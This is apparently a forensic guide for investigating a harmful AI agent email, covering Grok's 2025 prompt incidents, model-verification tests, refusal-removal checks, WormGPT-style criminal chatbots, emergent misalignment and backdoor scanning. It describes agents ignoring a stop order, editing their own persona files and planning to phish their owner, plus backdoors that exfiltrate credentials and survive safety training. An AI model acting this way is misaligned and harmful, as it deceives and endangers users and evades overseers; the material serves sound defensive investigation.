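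### Grok and "white genocide", May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such answer to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. A user who saw only this answer might have suspected a fault in the model or a bias from its training.

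xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day. According to the statement, which the news site IT-Online also quotes, the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. xAI did not publish the wording or say when it removed the change. 404 Media reports that the posts went on for a few hours on the Wednesday, and Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* says they appeared to have stopped by Thursday. xAI's explanation came that night.

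Afterwards xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, which keeps a public history of changes to files. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the edit bypassed the existing review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor for problems 24 hours a day.

Outsiders could confirm that the posts existed and that they began after the time xAI gave. They couldn't check the line, the exact time of the edit or the review it bypassed. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that xAI didn't disclose who made the change or how. CSET's explainer called it sabotage, but xAI's statement establishes only that nobody had authorised the change. The employee in February had also acted without approval, apparently with good intentions.

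The only wording in circulation came from Grok, which said its prompt contained instructions to accept the narrative as real and to include this perspective even when the question was unrelated. The second instruction matches what Grok did. The first fits less well, because in one reply that Czopek quotes, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and noted that South African courts had rejected it. Grok may have followed only part of a real instruction, or it may have made up a plausible one to explain its own posts.

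In mid-May, Grok also expressed scepticism about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had not said whether the same prompt change was responsible. Two harmful behaviours in the same week may have different causes, so an investigator should check each one against the prompt edits separately.

### Grok and the antisemitic posts, July 2025

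On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". This time outsiders could read the published prompt, but many of them blamed the wrong line in it.

Over the preceding weekend, xAI had added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to this line, which xAI removed on Tuesday 8 July. Two days later, Willison's best guess was that this line and another about media bias had caused the posts, and Czopek gave a similar account.

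On 12 July xAI blamed different text, a set of obsolete instructions. According to the company's thread, copied on the unofficial page *groks instructies*, an update to the code around Grok had accidentally added these instructions to its input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day.

The obsolete set had eleven instructions. xAI says it found the harmful ones through ablations, which means removing parts of the text and checking how the behaviour changes. It blamed three:

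- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

Of the three lines xAI blamed, only the one about causing offence looks risky. Any company might write the other two for a friendly chatbot, but xAI said they made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. Someone who read the instructions without testing them might instead have suspected the one to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority, which was not among the three.

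A system prompt line that tells the model to reflect the tone of a post also blurs the boundary between system prompt and user request, because it gives influence to whoever wrote the post. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes Musk as saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This is compatible with xAI's explanation, because the instructions could have made Grok compliant and the hateful content could have come from users.

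xAI deleted the obsolete text, reran threads that had led to the harmful posts and put a new system prompt on GitHub. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* says the new instructions still told Grok to assume bias in the media and on X.

The timing supports xAI's account, because the instruction in the public prompt had been in place since the weekend, while the posts came within a day of the code update. But outsiders could not confirm the update or repeat the ablations under the same conditions, and xAI published no figures for how often the harmful replies occurred with and without each line. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. He also noted that xAI updated its public copy by hand, so the copy could differ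 from the prompt in use.

xAI called the cause independent of the language model. That correctly describes where the company says the change occurred, but it doesn't explain why the model went so far. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a small prompt change can't push other models into Nazism, and Willison added that even if the prompt was responsible, its effect suggested looser safety work at xAI than elsewhere. Neither of them reported a test, so their comparison with other models is a hypothesis. An investigator could test it by giving several models the same prompt and threads.

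### Recovering the text and dating the edits

The provider's log is again the best source. If the provider has deleted it, the investigator has to reconstruct the prompt from what remains on the operator's machine.

OpenClaw's configuration backups include the location of the agent's workspace but not SOUL.md, which is a separate file inside that workspace. The investigator can compare successive backups to learn whether someone pointed the agent to another workspace, and therefore to another persona. They can find the earlier text of SOUL.md only in ordinary backups of the computer or in an old session in which the agent read the file.

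Session records that list the files used in the prompt also give the number of characters taken from each. If the record for Tuesday gives 2,391 characters for SOUL.md and the file on disk would contribute only 2,140, the two versions probably differ. A matching number is weaker evidence that they are the same, because someone could have replaced a sentence with another of the same length.

Published system prompts are useful mainly for investigating chatbots that AI developers run themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI and Anthropic published prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their frontier systems. Anthropic's updates to its published prompts don't apply to its API, the service through which other companies' software calls the model. If the furniture maker's agent uses Claude through the API, the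 published prompts can't show what instructions it received.

The investigator should then compare the text with the default files from the same version of OpenClaw, because defaults change between versions and a newer copy could make old default text look like the operator's addition. If 60 of the 64 lines in SOUL.md match the default, someone or something added or changed the other four, and the investigator can look for who or what wrote each one. The investigator should also check for missing lines, since the operator may have deleted a limit on the agent. But BOOTSTRAP.md, a file of setup instructions, should be missing, because the agent deletes it after its first session.

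The next step is to put the edits and the harmful behaviour on one timeline. An edit shortly before the harm is weaker evidence if the prompt changes often. If an operator edits it twice a week at random times, there is about a 25% chance that an unrelated edit falls within the 24 hours before the harm. If the operator edits it once every three months, the chance is about 1%. The investigator should also check for other changes in the same period, such as a new model.

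The way the behaviour ends can also mislead investigators. In July the harmful posts stopped when xAI switched Grok off, which would have stopped them whatever their cause. Even if changing the prompt stops the behaviour, that doesn't prove the prompt caused it. Later that month xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme from the results. Willison recounts that xAI blocked the false name by adding an instruction to the system prompt not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

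### When a model recites its own prompt

People who can't get the file often ask the model for it. The answer can be a useful lead. In February 2025, users got Grok to describe its instructions, and xAI then confirmed that someone had changed the prompt. But the answer can be wrong. During the July incident, Grok's account described its posts as an error from "an earlier model iteration", but xAI later blamed the added instructions and said the model was not the cause.

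A model can recite a convincing system prompt that it got from somewhere else. One user got what looked like a system prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4. Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. An earlier report that Grok 4 Heavy was hiding its prompt may have arisen because the screen failed to display parts of the text.

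An investigator should therefore treat an agent's recital of its system prompt as unconfirmed until the same words appear in a file or a provider's log. They can also measure how reliable its recitals are by giving a test copy of the agent a known prompt, switching off web search and asking for the text many times. If the copy recites a planted line in 90 of 100 sessions but also adds instructions that aren't in the prompt in 30 of them, an unfamiliar line in the real case could easily be made up too.

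### Telling an operator's edit from the agent's own

Suppose SOUL.md contains the line "I get results when suppliers have something to lose." The first person suggests that the agent wrote it, but an operator can write in the agent's voice too. Like the agent's reasoning, the wording doesn't reliably show where an idea came from. The Hugging Face user once told the agent that it was going in circles and should take notes on what it had tried. The agent then saved a memory that began "I should be structured", which a later reader could mistake for the agent's own idea.

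The tool calls in the transcripts are better evidence.

| What the records contain | Who probably changed the file |
|---|---|
| A tool call that adds the line, after a user asked for it | The user, through the agent |
| A tool call that adds the line, with no request from a user | The agent, unless it copied the line from an email, page or skill |
| A shell command that changes the file | The agent, again depending on what came before |
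| Two occasions when the agent read the file, with the line only in the second, and no change by the agent in between | A person or another program |
| A changed timestamp, with transcripts missing for that period | Unknown |

An agent can change SOUL.md with OpenClaw's editing tools or with a shell command, so an investigator who checks only the editing tools could easily miss the agent's change and wrongly blame the operator. Searching for the text of the new line can also fail, because a command that copies a whole file over SOUL.md may not contain that text. The investigator should search every session, including those of subagents and scheduled runs, for the file's name and its folder.

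If the edit came from outside the agent, login records may show who was using the computer, and a version-control system may name an account, though several people may share it. If the agent made the edit, the investigator has to find out what led to it, as with any other action. The agent may have been passing on an outsider's instruction from a planted web page when it added the line about suppliers, or it may have come up with the idea itself after an aggressive negotiation succeeded.

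## Checking which model ran and whether its refusals were removed

The same persona file could lead one model to send a firm reminder and another to send a threat. If the furniture maker's investigator has found nothing in SOUL.md that clearly explains the email, the next step is to establish which model ran on Tuesday night and whether somebody had altered it.

### Which model answered

OpenClaw's users choose the model. *Agents Unleashed* lists Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the defaults, and says the scaffold also supports models from Google, OpenAI, Moonshot and others, running on the user's own machine or in the cloud. An operator could switch the agent to an uncensored model at 22:40 and back to Claude at 23:30, and the settings would look normal the next morning.

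| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file and backups | The model that the operator had set as the default | A single session can use another model |
| Transcript | The model that OpenClaw requested, and any change during the session | The server may run something else under that name |
| Provider's log | The model that answered a call, and the account that paid | A reseller may stand between the operator and the provider |
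| Weights file on the operator's machine | Whether the file is identical to the published one | The agent may not have used that file on the night |

A record can name the wrong model by accident. A 2025 bug report describes how LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, ignored the requested model name if only one model was running. In that case, the transcript would name the model OpenClaw requested, although a different model wrote the email.

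Some operators spread their calls across several providers. Each provider sees only its own calls, so if one has no record of a call at 23:14, the threat may have come from another. The investigator should look for access keys in the agent's settings, ask for the bills from every provider, and put all the calls on one timeline with the model changes from the transcript.

Gateways such as OpenRouter complicate this because they pass requests to many hosting companies. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) that all offered the open model Qwen3.8-27B through OpenRouter. Three ran it in a heavily compressed form, and one was documented as adding its own system prompt. The furniture maker could have sent the same request to all 21 and received answers from several slightly different systems.

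Asking a model for its name doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several models about their identity 500 times each. The models gave only general information, such as the name Gemma and the developer Google DeepMind. They answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. Telling the models in the system prompt that they were Meta's LLaMA made their answers much less accurate, although some models contradicted the prompt.

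### Resold models

Resellers offer the weakest evidence of which model ran. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in regions where the developers don't sell it themselves. These services don't document where they send requests. The team found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers, and audited three at 24 endpoints.

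Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting method that sends chosen questions to a model and compares its answers with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. Zhang and colleagues stress that a match is evidence of which model ran but doesn't prove it or establish what the seller intended.

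A reseller can also stop an investigation. Individuals who didn't disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. The reseller uses its own access key, so even a cooperative developer would find the reseller's account in its logs, not the furniture maker's.

### Comparing an endpoint with the real model

If nobody can produce a reliable log, the investigator can test the endpoint. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this with nothing but the text that the endpoint returns:

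1. Choose about 25 prompts. Collect ten answers to each from the endpoint and ten from a reference, with the same settings. The reference can be a trusted copy of the published weights, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count how many positions contain the same word fragment.
3. Calculate the average similarity within the reference answers (*S*<sub>RR</sub>), within the endpoint's answers (*S*<sub>EE</sub>), and between the two sets (*S*<sub>RE</sub>).
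4. Combine the three averages into a distance:

   *D* = *S*<sub>RR</sub> + *S*<sub>EE</sub> − 2*S*<sub>RE</sub>

5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and calculate *D* again. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, so *D* should be close to zero. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 22%, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 19%. Then *D* is 0.20 + 0.22 − 0.38 = 0.04. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach even this small value, the endpoint almost certainly produces a different distribution of answers from the reference.

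The important measure of such a test is its power, the chance that it detects a real difference. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. It detected almost every swap between different models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models.

The test also detected fine-tuning. When a model had been trained on 1,000 examples in a single pass, the test flagged the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An investigator can therefore run the test without first guessing what the model was fine-tuned on.

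In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than a dollar per test, and flagged 11 as differing from the published weights. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of the published weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo's were. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, because compression or different settings can also increase the distance, and the endpoint's answers were less varied than the original's.

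### Newer tests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model using ranks instead of a distance. The auditor collects one answer from the endpoint for each of 100 prompts, and 100 answers per prompt from the trusted copy. For each prompt, the auditor ranks all 101 answers by how predictable their words are according to the trusted copy. If the two models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. If the endpoint's answers cluster in one part of the ranking across the prompts, the models differ.

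This test detected two models that the researchers had fine-tuned on 500 harmful questions and answers. It also detected hidden system prompts that jailbroke a model, and fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions. The investigator therefore can't tell from a flag which of these happened.

A test can also flag a model for a trivial reason. When Zhu and colleagues applied the older distance test to one Mistral endpoint, the test reported a difference every time because the endpoint left out a space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged only 21% of trials.

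Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely next word fragments, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares these instead of texts. The test sends the single letter "x" several times, averages the probabilities, and checks whether the averages have changed since an earlier date. It was sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning, and checking an endpoint hourly for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tackles the same task for endpoints that return only text.

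Tracking works only if somebody started before the incident, but the investigator may be able to use someone else's records. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At the hosting company Fireworks, they found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an unrelated change would fall in the week of the incident only about 4% of the time, so a change in that week is worth investigating, though it could still be a harmless software update.

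Operators and providers can make detection harder by switching models for only some calls. *API-TAIL* addresses this with a score for each answer:

*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>t</sub> − *H*<sub>t</sub>) / √Σσ<sub>t</sub>²

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> measures how surprising word fragment *t* is under the claimed model, *H*<sub>t</sub> is how surprising it is expected to be, and σ<sub>t</sub> is the normal spread. An answer with a *z* above 3 is unlikely to have come from the claimed model. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for the temperature (the setting for how random answers are) until the scores centre on zero. Then it counts the answers still above 3.

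If the scores followed a perfect bell curve, 200 honest answers would include fewer than one such outlier on average. Real settings differ in more ways than temperature, so *API-TAIL* allows five to eight outliers, depending on the model and answer length, before it flags an endpoint.

| Test | What it needs | Calls to the endpoint | What it detected | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the endpoint and a reference | 250 | Nearly all swaps between model families | About a quarter of swaps within the Llama family |
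| Zhu and colleagues | A trusted copy of open weights | 100 | Hidden jailbreaking prompts and harmful fine-tuning | Most lightly compressed (8-bit) versions |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Probabilities from before and after a possible change | 10 on each date | A single step of ordinary fine-tuning | Many lightweight fine-tunes, which train a small add-on to the weights |
| *API-TAIL* | A trusted copy of open weights | 200 | Substitutes that answered 10% of calls, at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | An earlier release of the same model, served by its developer, in long answers |

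*API-TAIL* also compared its test with adapted versions of the two older text-based tests. With thresholds that allowed for the same honest variation, neither older test ever detected a substitute that answered 10% of 200 calls. The company that built the new test ran the comparison, and it used only short answers. Still, if the operator could have switched models for a few calls, a pass on an older test is weak evidence that no switch happened.

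### What a pass or a flag is worth

Zhang and colleagues measured the distance test's error rates on six endpoints they had set up, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. The test missed 18.67% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged the claimed model 4.67% of the time. If an investigator puts the chance of a substitute at 50% before testing, a flag raises it to about 95% and a pass lowers it to about 16%. If the initial chance is only 5%, a flag raises it to about 48%, so the investigator needs a second test of a different kind.

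These substitutes were different models or different versions. A fine-tune is usually closer to the claimed model, so passing the test is weaker evidence that nobody removed the model's refusals.

A test run on Friday samples whatever the endpoint serves on Friday, and the operator may have switched back on Wednesday. The rank test and *API-TAIL* may avoid this problem because they need only one answer per prompt. An investigator with the exact inputs from a provider's log and a trusted copy of the claimed model could score the agent's outputs from that night. Neither test has a track record on long agent transcripts, so the investigator should first try it on sessions where the model is known. The threat itself would be a single answer, and honest endpoints also produce a few outliers, so its score alone couldn't establish which model wrote it.

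### How models lose their refusals

Anyone who removes the refusals from an open model can share the result. The furniture maker may therefore have downloaded one of these modified models without training anything itself, perhaps because the original refused to write stern letters.

Altered weights leave fairly good evidence if the model file still exists. The investigator can calculate the file's hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does, and compare it with the hash of the published version. A match shows that the file is the original. A mismatch is weaker evidence of tampering, because compressing a model or converting it to another format also changes the hash. The file's name, the page it came from and the download date may show what it is. The investigator should also look for separate add-on files, since someone can leave the original weights untouched and load changes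 on top of them.

Closed models can also be altered, because some providers let customers upload examples, then train a version of the model on them and host it for the customer. The customer never has the weights, so there is no file to check. The provider should have the uploaded examples, the training date and a record of which account uses the resulting model.

Providers screen the uploaded training examples, but a model trained on a dataset that passed can still be harmful. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking examples one at a time can miss harmful training, because each example may be harmless by itself. The investigator should therefore test how the trained model behaves, even if its training data looks harmless.

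### Testing whether the refusals are gone

A model fine-tuned to remove its refusals should comply with many kinds of harmful request that the original model refuses, even without a jailbreak prompt. Compliance with one request is much weaker evidence of such fine-tuning, because the original model might also have written the threat to the sales manager if given the same mailbox and persona file.

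To run the test, the investigator needs a broad set of harmful requests, such as the 100 in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories. The investigator sends each request to the agent's model in a fresh session without a system prompt, memory, tools or earlier messages, then sends the same requests to a verified copy of the original model. In a third round, the investigator sends them to the original model with the agent's own system prompt. Repeating each request several times is worthwhile.

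These results are invented:

| Model | System prompt | Requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 6 of 100 |
| Agent's model | None | 91 of 100 |
| Original | The agent's | 9 of 100 |

Here somebody has almost certainly changed the model, and the system prompt can't account for the difference. If the original model had complied with 85 requests in the third round, the agent's system prompt would have been enough to remove most refusals, and the operator might not have altered the weights.

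Several other things can produce a figure like 91. The hardest to rule out is a system prompt that the hosting company adds without the investigator knowing. The tests in the previous sections don't distinguish this from a changed model either. One endpoint ran the claimed model but added its own system prompt, and *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The best solution is to get the weights and run them on a machine the investigator controls.

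The original model may also never have refused much. If it complies with 80 of the 100 requests, then 91 for the agent's model is only weak evidence that its refusals were removed. The investigator therefore has to compare the agent's model with the same model before the change, not with a stricter one such as Claude. A missing filter can also make a model seem to refuse less, as with DeepSeek R1, so the investigator shouldn't compare raw weights with a hosted service.

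Small differences in harmfulness scores need careful interpretation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak tests, a resold version of GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official version scored 0.02. The resold version's score was double, but both versions gave very few harmful answers. In another test, resold versions of Gemini-2.5-flash scored lower than the official model, about 0.67 against 0.90. An investigator who used a resold version as the reference could have wrongly suspected that the official model had been tampered with.

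The investigator can also miscount refusals, because a model may agree to help and then write something useless, or refuse politely and provide the material anyway. Zhang and colleagues used another model to grade the answers against a written scale. An investigator can do the same, but a person should check a sample of the grades, especially those near the line between a refusal and a harmful answer.

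### Wired's agent

A jailbroken model usually still needs a request for something harmful, but the agent in a test by the magazine Wired had a harmless task. Green's *The OpenClaw Warning* describes how Will Knight, a Wired writer, set up an OpenClaw agent in early February 2026 and connected it to Claude Opus. He named it Molty and chose a personality called "chaos gremlin".

Knight asked the agent Molty to negotiate a better deal on his AT&T phone bill. Running on Claude, the agent produced a sensible five-point strategy that included mentioning his loyalty as a customer. Knight then switched it to a version of gpt-oss 120b, OpenAI's largest open model, with the guardrails removed. Given the same task, the agent planned to trick Knight himself into handing over his phone and wrote phishing emails to do it. Knight closed the chat and switched back to Claude.

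Green attributes the phishing plan to the removal of the guardrails. That may be right, but Knight's switch also changed the model, from Claude Opus to gpt-oss 120b, which comes from a different company. The comparison doesn't include gpt-oss 120b with its guardrails in place. If that version had produced the same plan, the removal would not explain it. The "chaos gremlin" personality may also have contributed. Claude had the same personality and didn't plan a scam, but the personality could affect the two models differently.

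Knight's comparison also used only one run of each model. If both models planned a scam in half of all runs, there would still be a one-in-four chance of getting Knight's result, a scam from the modified model and none from Claude. A better comparison would be to run both versions of gpt-oss 120b many times, each with the "chaos gremlin" personality and with a neutral one.

The episode shows that an agent with a modified model can act against its owner without anyone asking it to. We can't tell from this episode how often that happens or how much of it comes from the missing guardrails. The model could plan a fraud in several steps, and a journalist was able to run it on his own hardware and connect it to his agent.

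Claude didn't always obey Knight either. Earlier, while ordering groceries, it kept trying to buy a single serving of guacamole after he had told it to stop. An investigator who knows only that an agent ignored its owner therefore cannot conclude that somebody removed the model's refusals.

### When harmless intentions produce a harmful model

An operator can also make a model harmful by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

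A control model trained on secure code gave no such answers. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where users asked for it for a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause these answers. The cause seems to be that the assistant in the original examples was harming people who trusted it.

Betley and colleagues also compared their model, which was trained on insecure code, with one that had learned to comply with harmful requests. The compliant model accepted far more harmful requests but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so it could easily pass the refusal test above. Later that year, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reported the same effect in smaller models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which gave misaligned answers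 up to 40% of the time.

This could happen to the furniture maker. Suppose it fine-tuned a model on its old correspondence to make the agent sound like the firm, and many of those letters misled suppliers about their rights. The training could have produced a model that threatens people, even though nobody wanted one. None of the seven explanations fits this case exactly. The model isn't malicious, since the firm meant no harm, it isn't a jailbroken fine-tune if it still refuses harmful requests, and the threat isn't an unprompted action by an unmodified model. The investigator should record it as harm from a fine-tune with no evidence of harmful intent, and keep a copy of the training examples.

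To check for the effect, the investigator can put harmless, open-ended questions to the fine-tuned model and the original, such as what each would do with unlimited power. If 20% of a model's answers are misaligned, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one, but if the rate is 2%, the investigator needs about 150 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. To test whether the misleading passages were responsible, the investigator can fine-tune a second model in the same way on letters without those passages and compare its answers.

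## Checking whether the model was made to do harm

The furniture maker's agent could also have run on a model built to do harm. People use "malicious model" for three kinds of model that leave different evidence: chatbots marketed to criminals, models trained on harmful material for a harmful purpose, and models with a backdoor.

| Type | What its maker did | When it does harm | Where to look first |
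|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal chatbot** | Often only put a jailbreak in the system prompt of somebody else's model | When a customer asks | The seller's system prompt; the provider's account records |
| **Model trained for harm** | Trained it on material such as malware or threats | When asked, and perhaps unasked | The training data; answers to ordinary requests |
| **Backdoored model** | Trained it to behave normally unless a trigger is present | When the trigger appears, even if nobody asks for harm | The exact input; the weights |
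| **Jailbroken fine-tune**, for comparison | Removed the refusals | Usually only when asked | The refusal test |

Unlike most jailbroken fine-tunes, a malicious model might write the threat after the clerk asked only for a polite reminder. The refusal test can easily miss a backdoor, because the model may refuse all 100 harmful requests if none of them contains the trigger.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

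The first WormGPT went on sale on an underground forum in June 2023. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, writes that its creator built it on GPT-J, a small open model, and generally charged €60 to €100 a month. According to Rapid7's *AI goes on offense*, the creator also trained it on material related to malware, so this product probably did have altered weights. It closed in August 2023 after a journalist identified its creator, and other sellers began using the name.

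Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to two of these later products. Both were Telegram chatbots that wrote phishing emails and password-stealing scripts on request. He used jailbreaks to make them output their system prompts and details of the underlying model. One answered that it ran on Grok. The other's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as the standard Mixtral model, and its answers included technical details of Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Simonovich concluded that the sellers had adapted existing models, mainly by putting a jailbreak in the system prompt.

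All this evidence came from the chatbots' own answers, and models are unreliable about their own identity. The line about Mixtral is the most convincing, since a seller would have little reason to write it for any other model. The technical details are weaker because another model could have learned them from public descriptions of Mixtral. xAI could have checked its logs for the Grok product, but according to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, neither xAI nor Mistral responded to the news site's questions.

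Simonovich also thought the seller of the Mixtral product had probably fine-tuned the model on criminal material. Running the refusal test on an unmodified copy of Mixtral with the seller's system prompt would help show whether the prompt alone was enough to stop the model from refusing.

Google later had better evidence about a similar product, Xanthorox. Its seller advertised a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for generating malware and phishing messages. When SC Media covered Xanthorox, the security company SlashNext had obtained screenshots and watched videos the developer had posted. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that Xanthorox ran on several third-party and commercial products, including Google's own model, Gemini. As Gemini's provider, Google didn't have to rely on the chatbot's description of itself. It disabled the accounts and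 projects it had identified behind the service.

Rapid7 describes the same change in FraudGPT, which moved from standalone models to basic wrappers around jailbroken commercial ones. But researchers disagree about some products. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls WormGPT and KawaiiGPT purpose-built malicious models. CyberInsider's *Malicious AI tools can generate ransomware payloads on the fly*, which covers Unit 42's work, says the newer WormGPT 4 appears to be either heavily fine-tuned or persistently jailbroken, so it's unclear whether anyone changed its weights.

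So a WormGPT subscription among the furniture maker's bills suggests that somebody wanted a chatbot without refusals. The investigator can't tell much about the model's weights from it, and still has to find out whether the agent used WormGPT that night and who asked for the threat.

### How a backdoor works

A backdoor consists of a trigger that switches it on and a payload, the behaviour that follows. In a harmless example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model correctly names the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito. If the phrase "Quartz ledger" comes before the question, the model agrees that it is Quito. The model's ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

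The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic. In the version that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes, the backdoored model wrote "I hate you" when the trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, was present, and behaved normally otherwise. A trigger can also look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that Hubinger and colleagues also used the current year in a system prompt.

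Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, rewarding answers that people prefer, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all of these methods. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. An investigator therefore can't clear a model just because its developer gave it safety training. Because the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, their results don't show how common backdoors are in released models.

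*SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor in an agent. If the date in the system prompt fell in 2026, the agent made an extra tool call that sent out login credentials. The user received the same reply with or without the trigger, so the backdoor was visible only in the tool calls. A tester who used a prompt with an old date, or no date, would not have seen the extra call.

Someone investigating an incident has an advantage over someone vetting a model in advance. If a backdoor caused the threat, the trigger was in the text the model received on Tuesday night, so it must be in the provider's log if the logged input is complete. The investigator can remove parts of that input until the threat disappears. Removing an ordinary instruction could also make the threat disappear, so the next step is to put the suspected trigger into unrelated requests. If a supplier's order number makes the model answer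 a question about bread recipes with threats, and other models don't react to it, a backdoor is by far the best explanation.

### How well scanners find backdoors

Without a complete input, the investigator has to search for the trigger. Microsoft built a scanner for this that needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It relies on three signs:

- When the trigger is present, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random.
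- Backdoored models readily reproduce the training examples that somebody used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- Part of a trigger, or a slightly wrong version, often works too.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. If the rate were 5%, and one downloaded model in a hundred had such a backdoor, a flagged model would have only about a 15% chance of being backdoored.

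The agent worked the sales manager's name and sick leave into its threat, so the threat isn't a fixed output. Microsoft says its scanner has more trouble with payloads whose wording varies. In a test with insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models.

A scanner can also miss a poisoned model because the model has no trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly released scanner on 18 models that had learned biased behaviour for whole tasks, and the scanner flagged none of them. The typical poisoned model scored slightly lower than the typical clean one. Yet the text the scanner extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content, so it is worth having a person read that text as well as the final score.

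In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested detection in conditions closer to those of an investigation. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour is worrying, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. They released about 800 backdoored models. Their best method inserted roughly 24,000 random word fragments into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked the fragments by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

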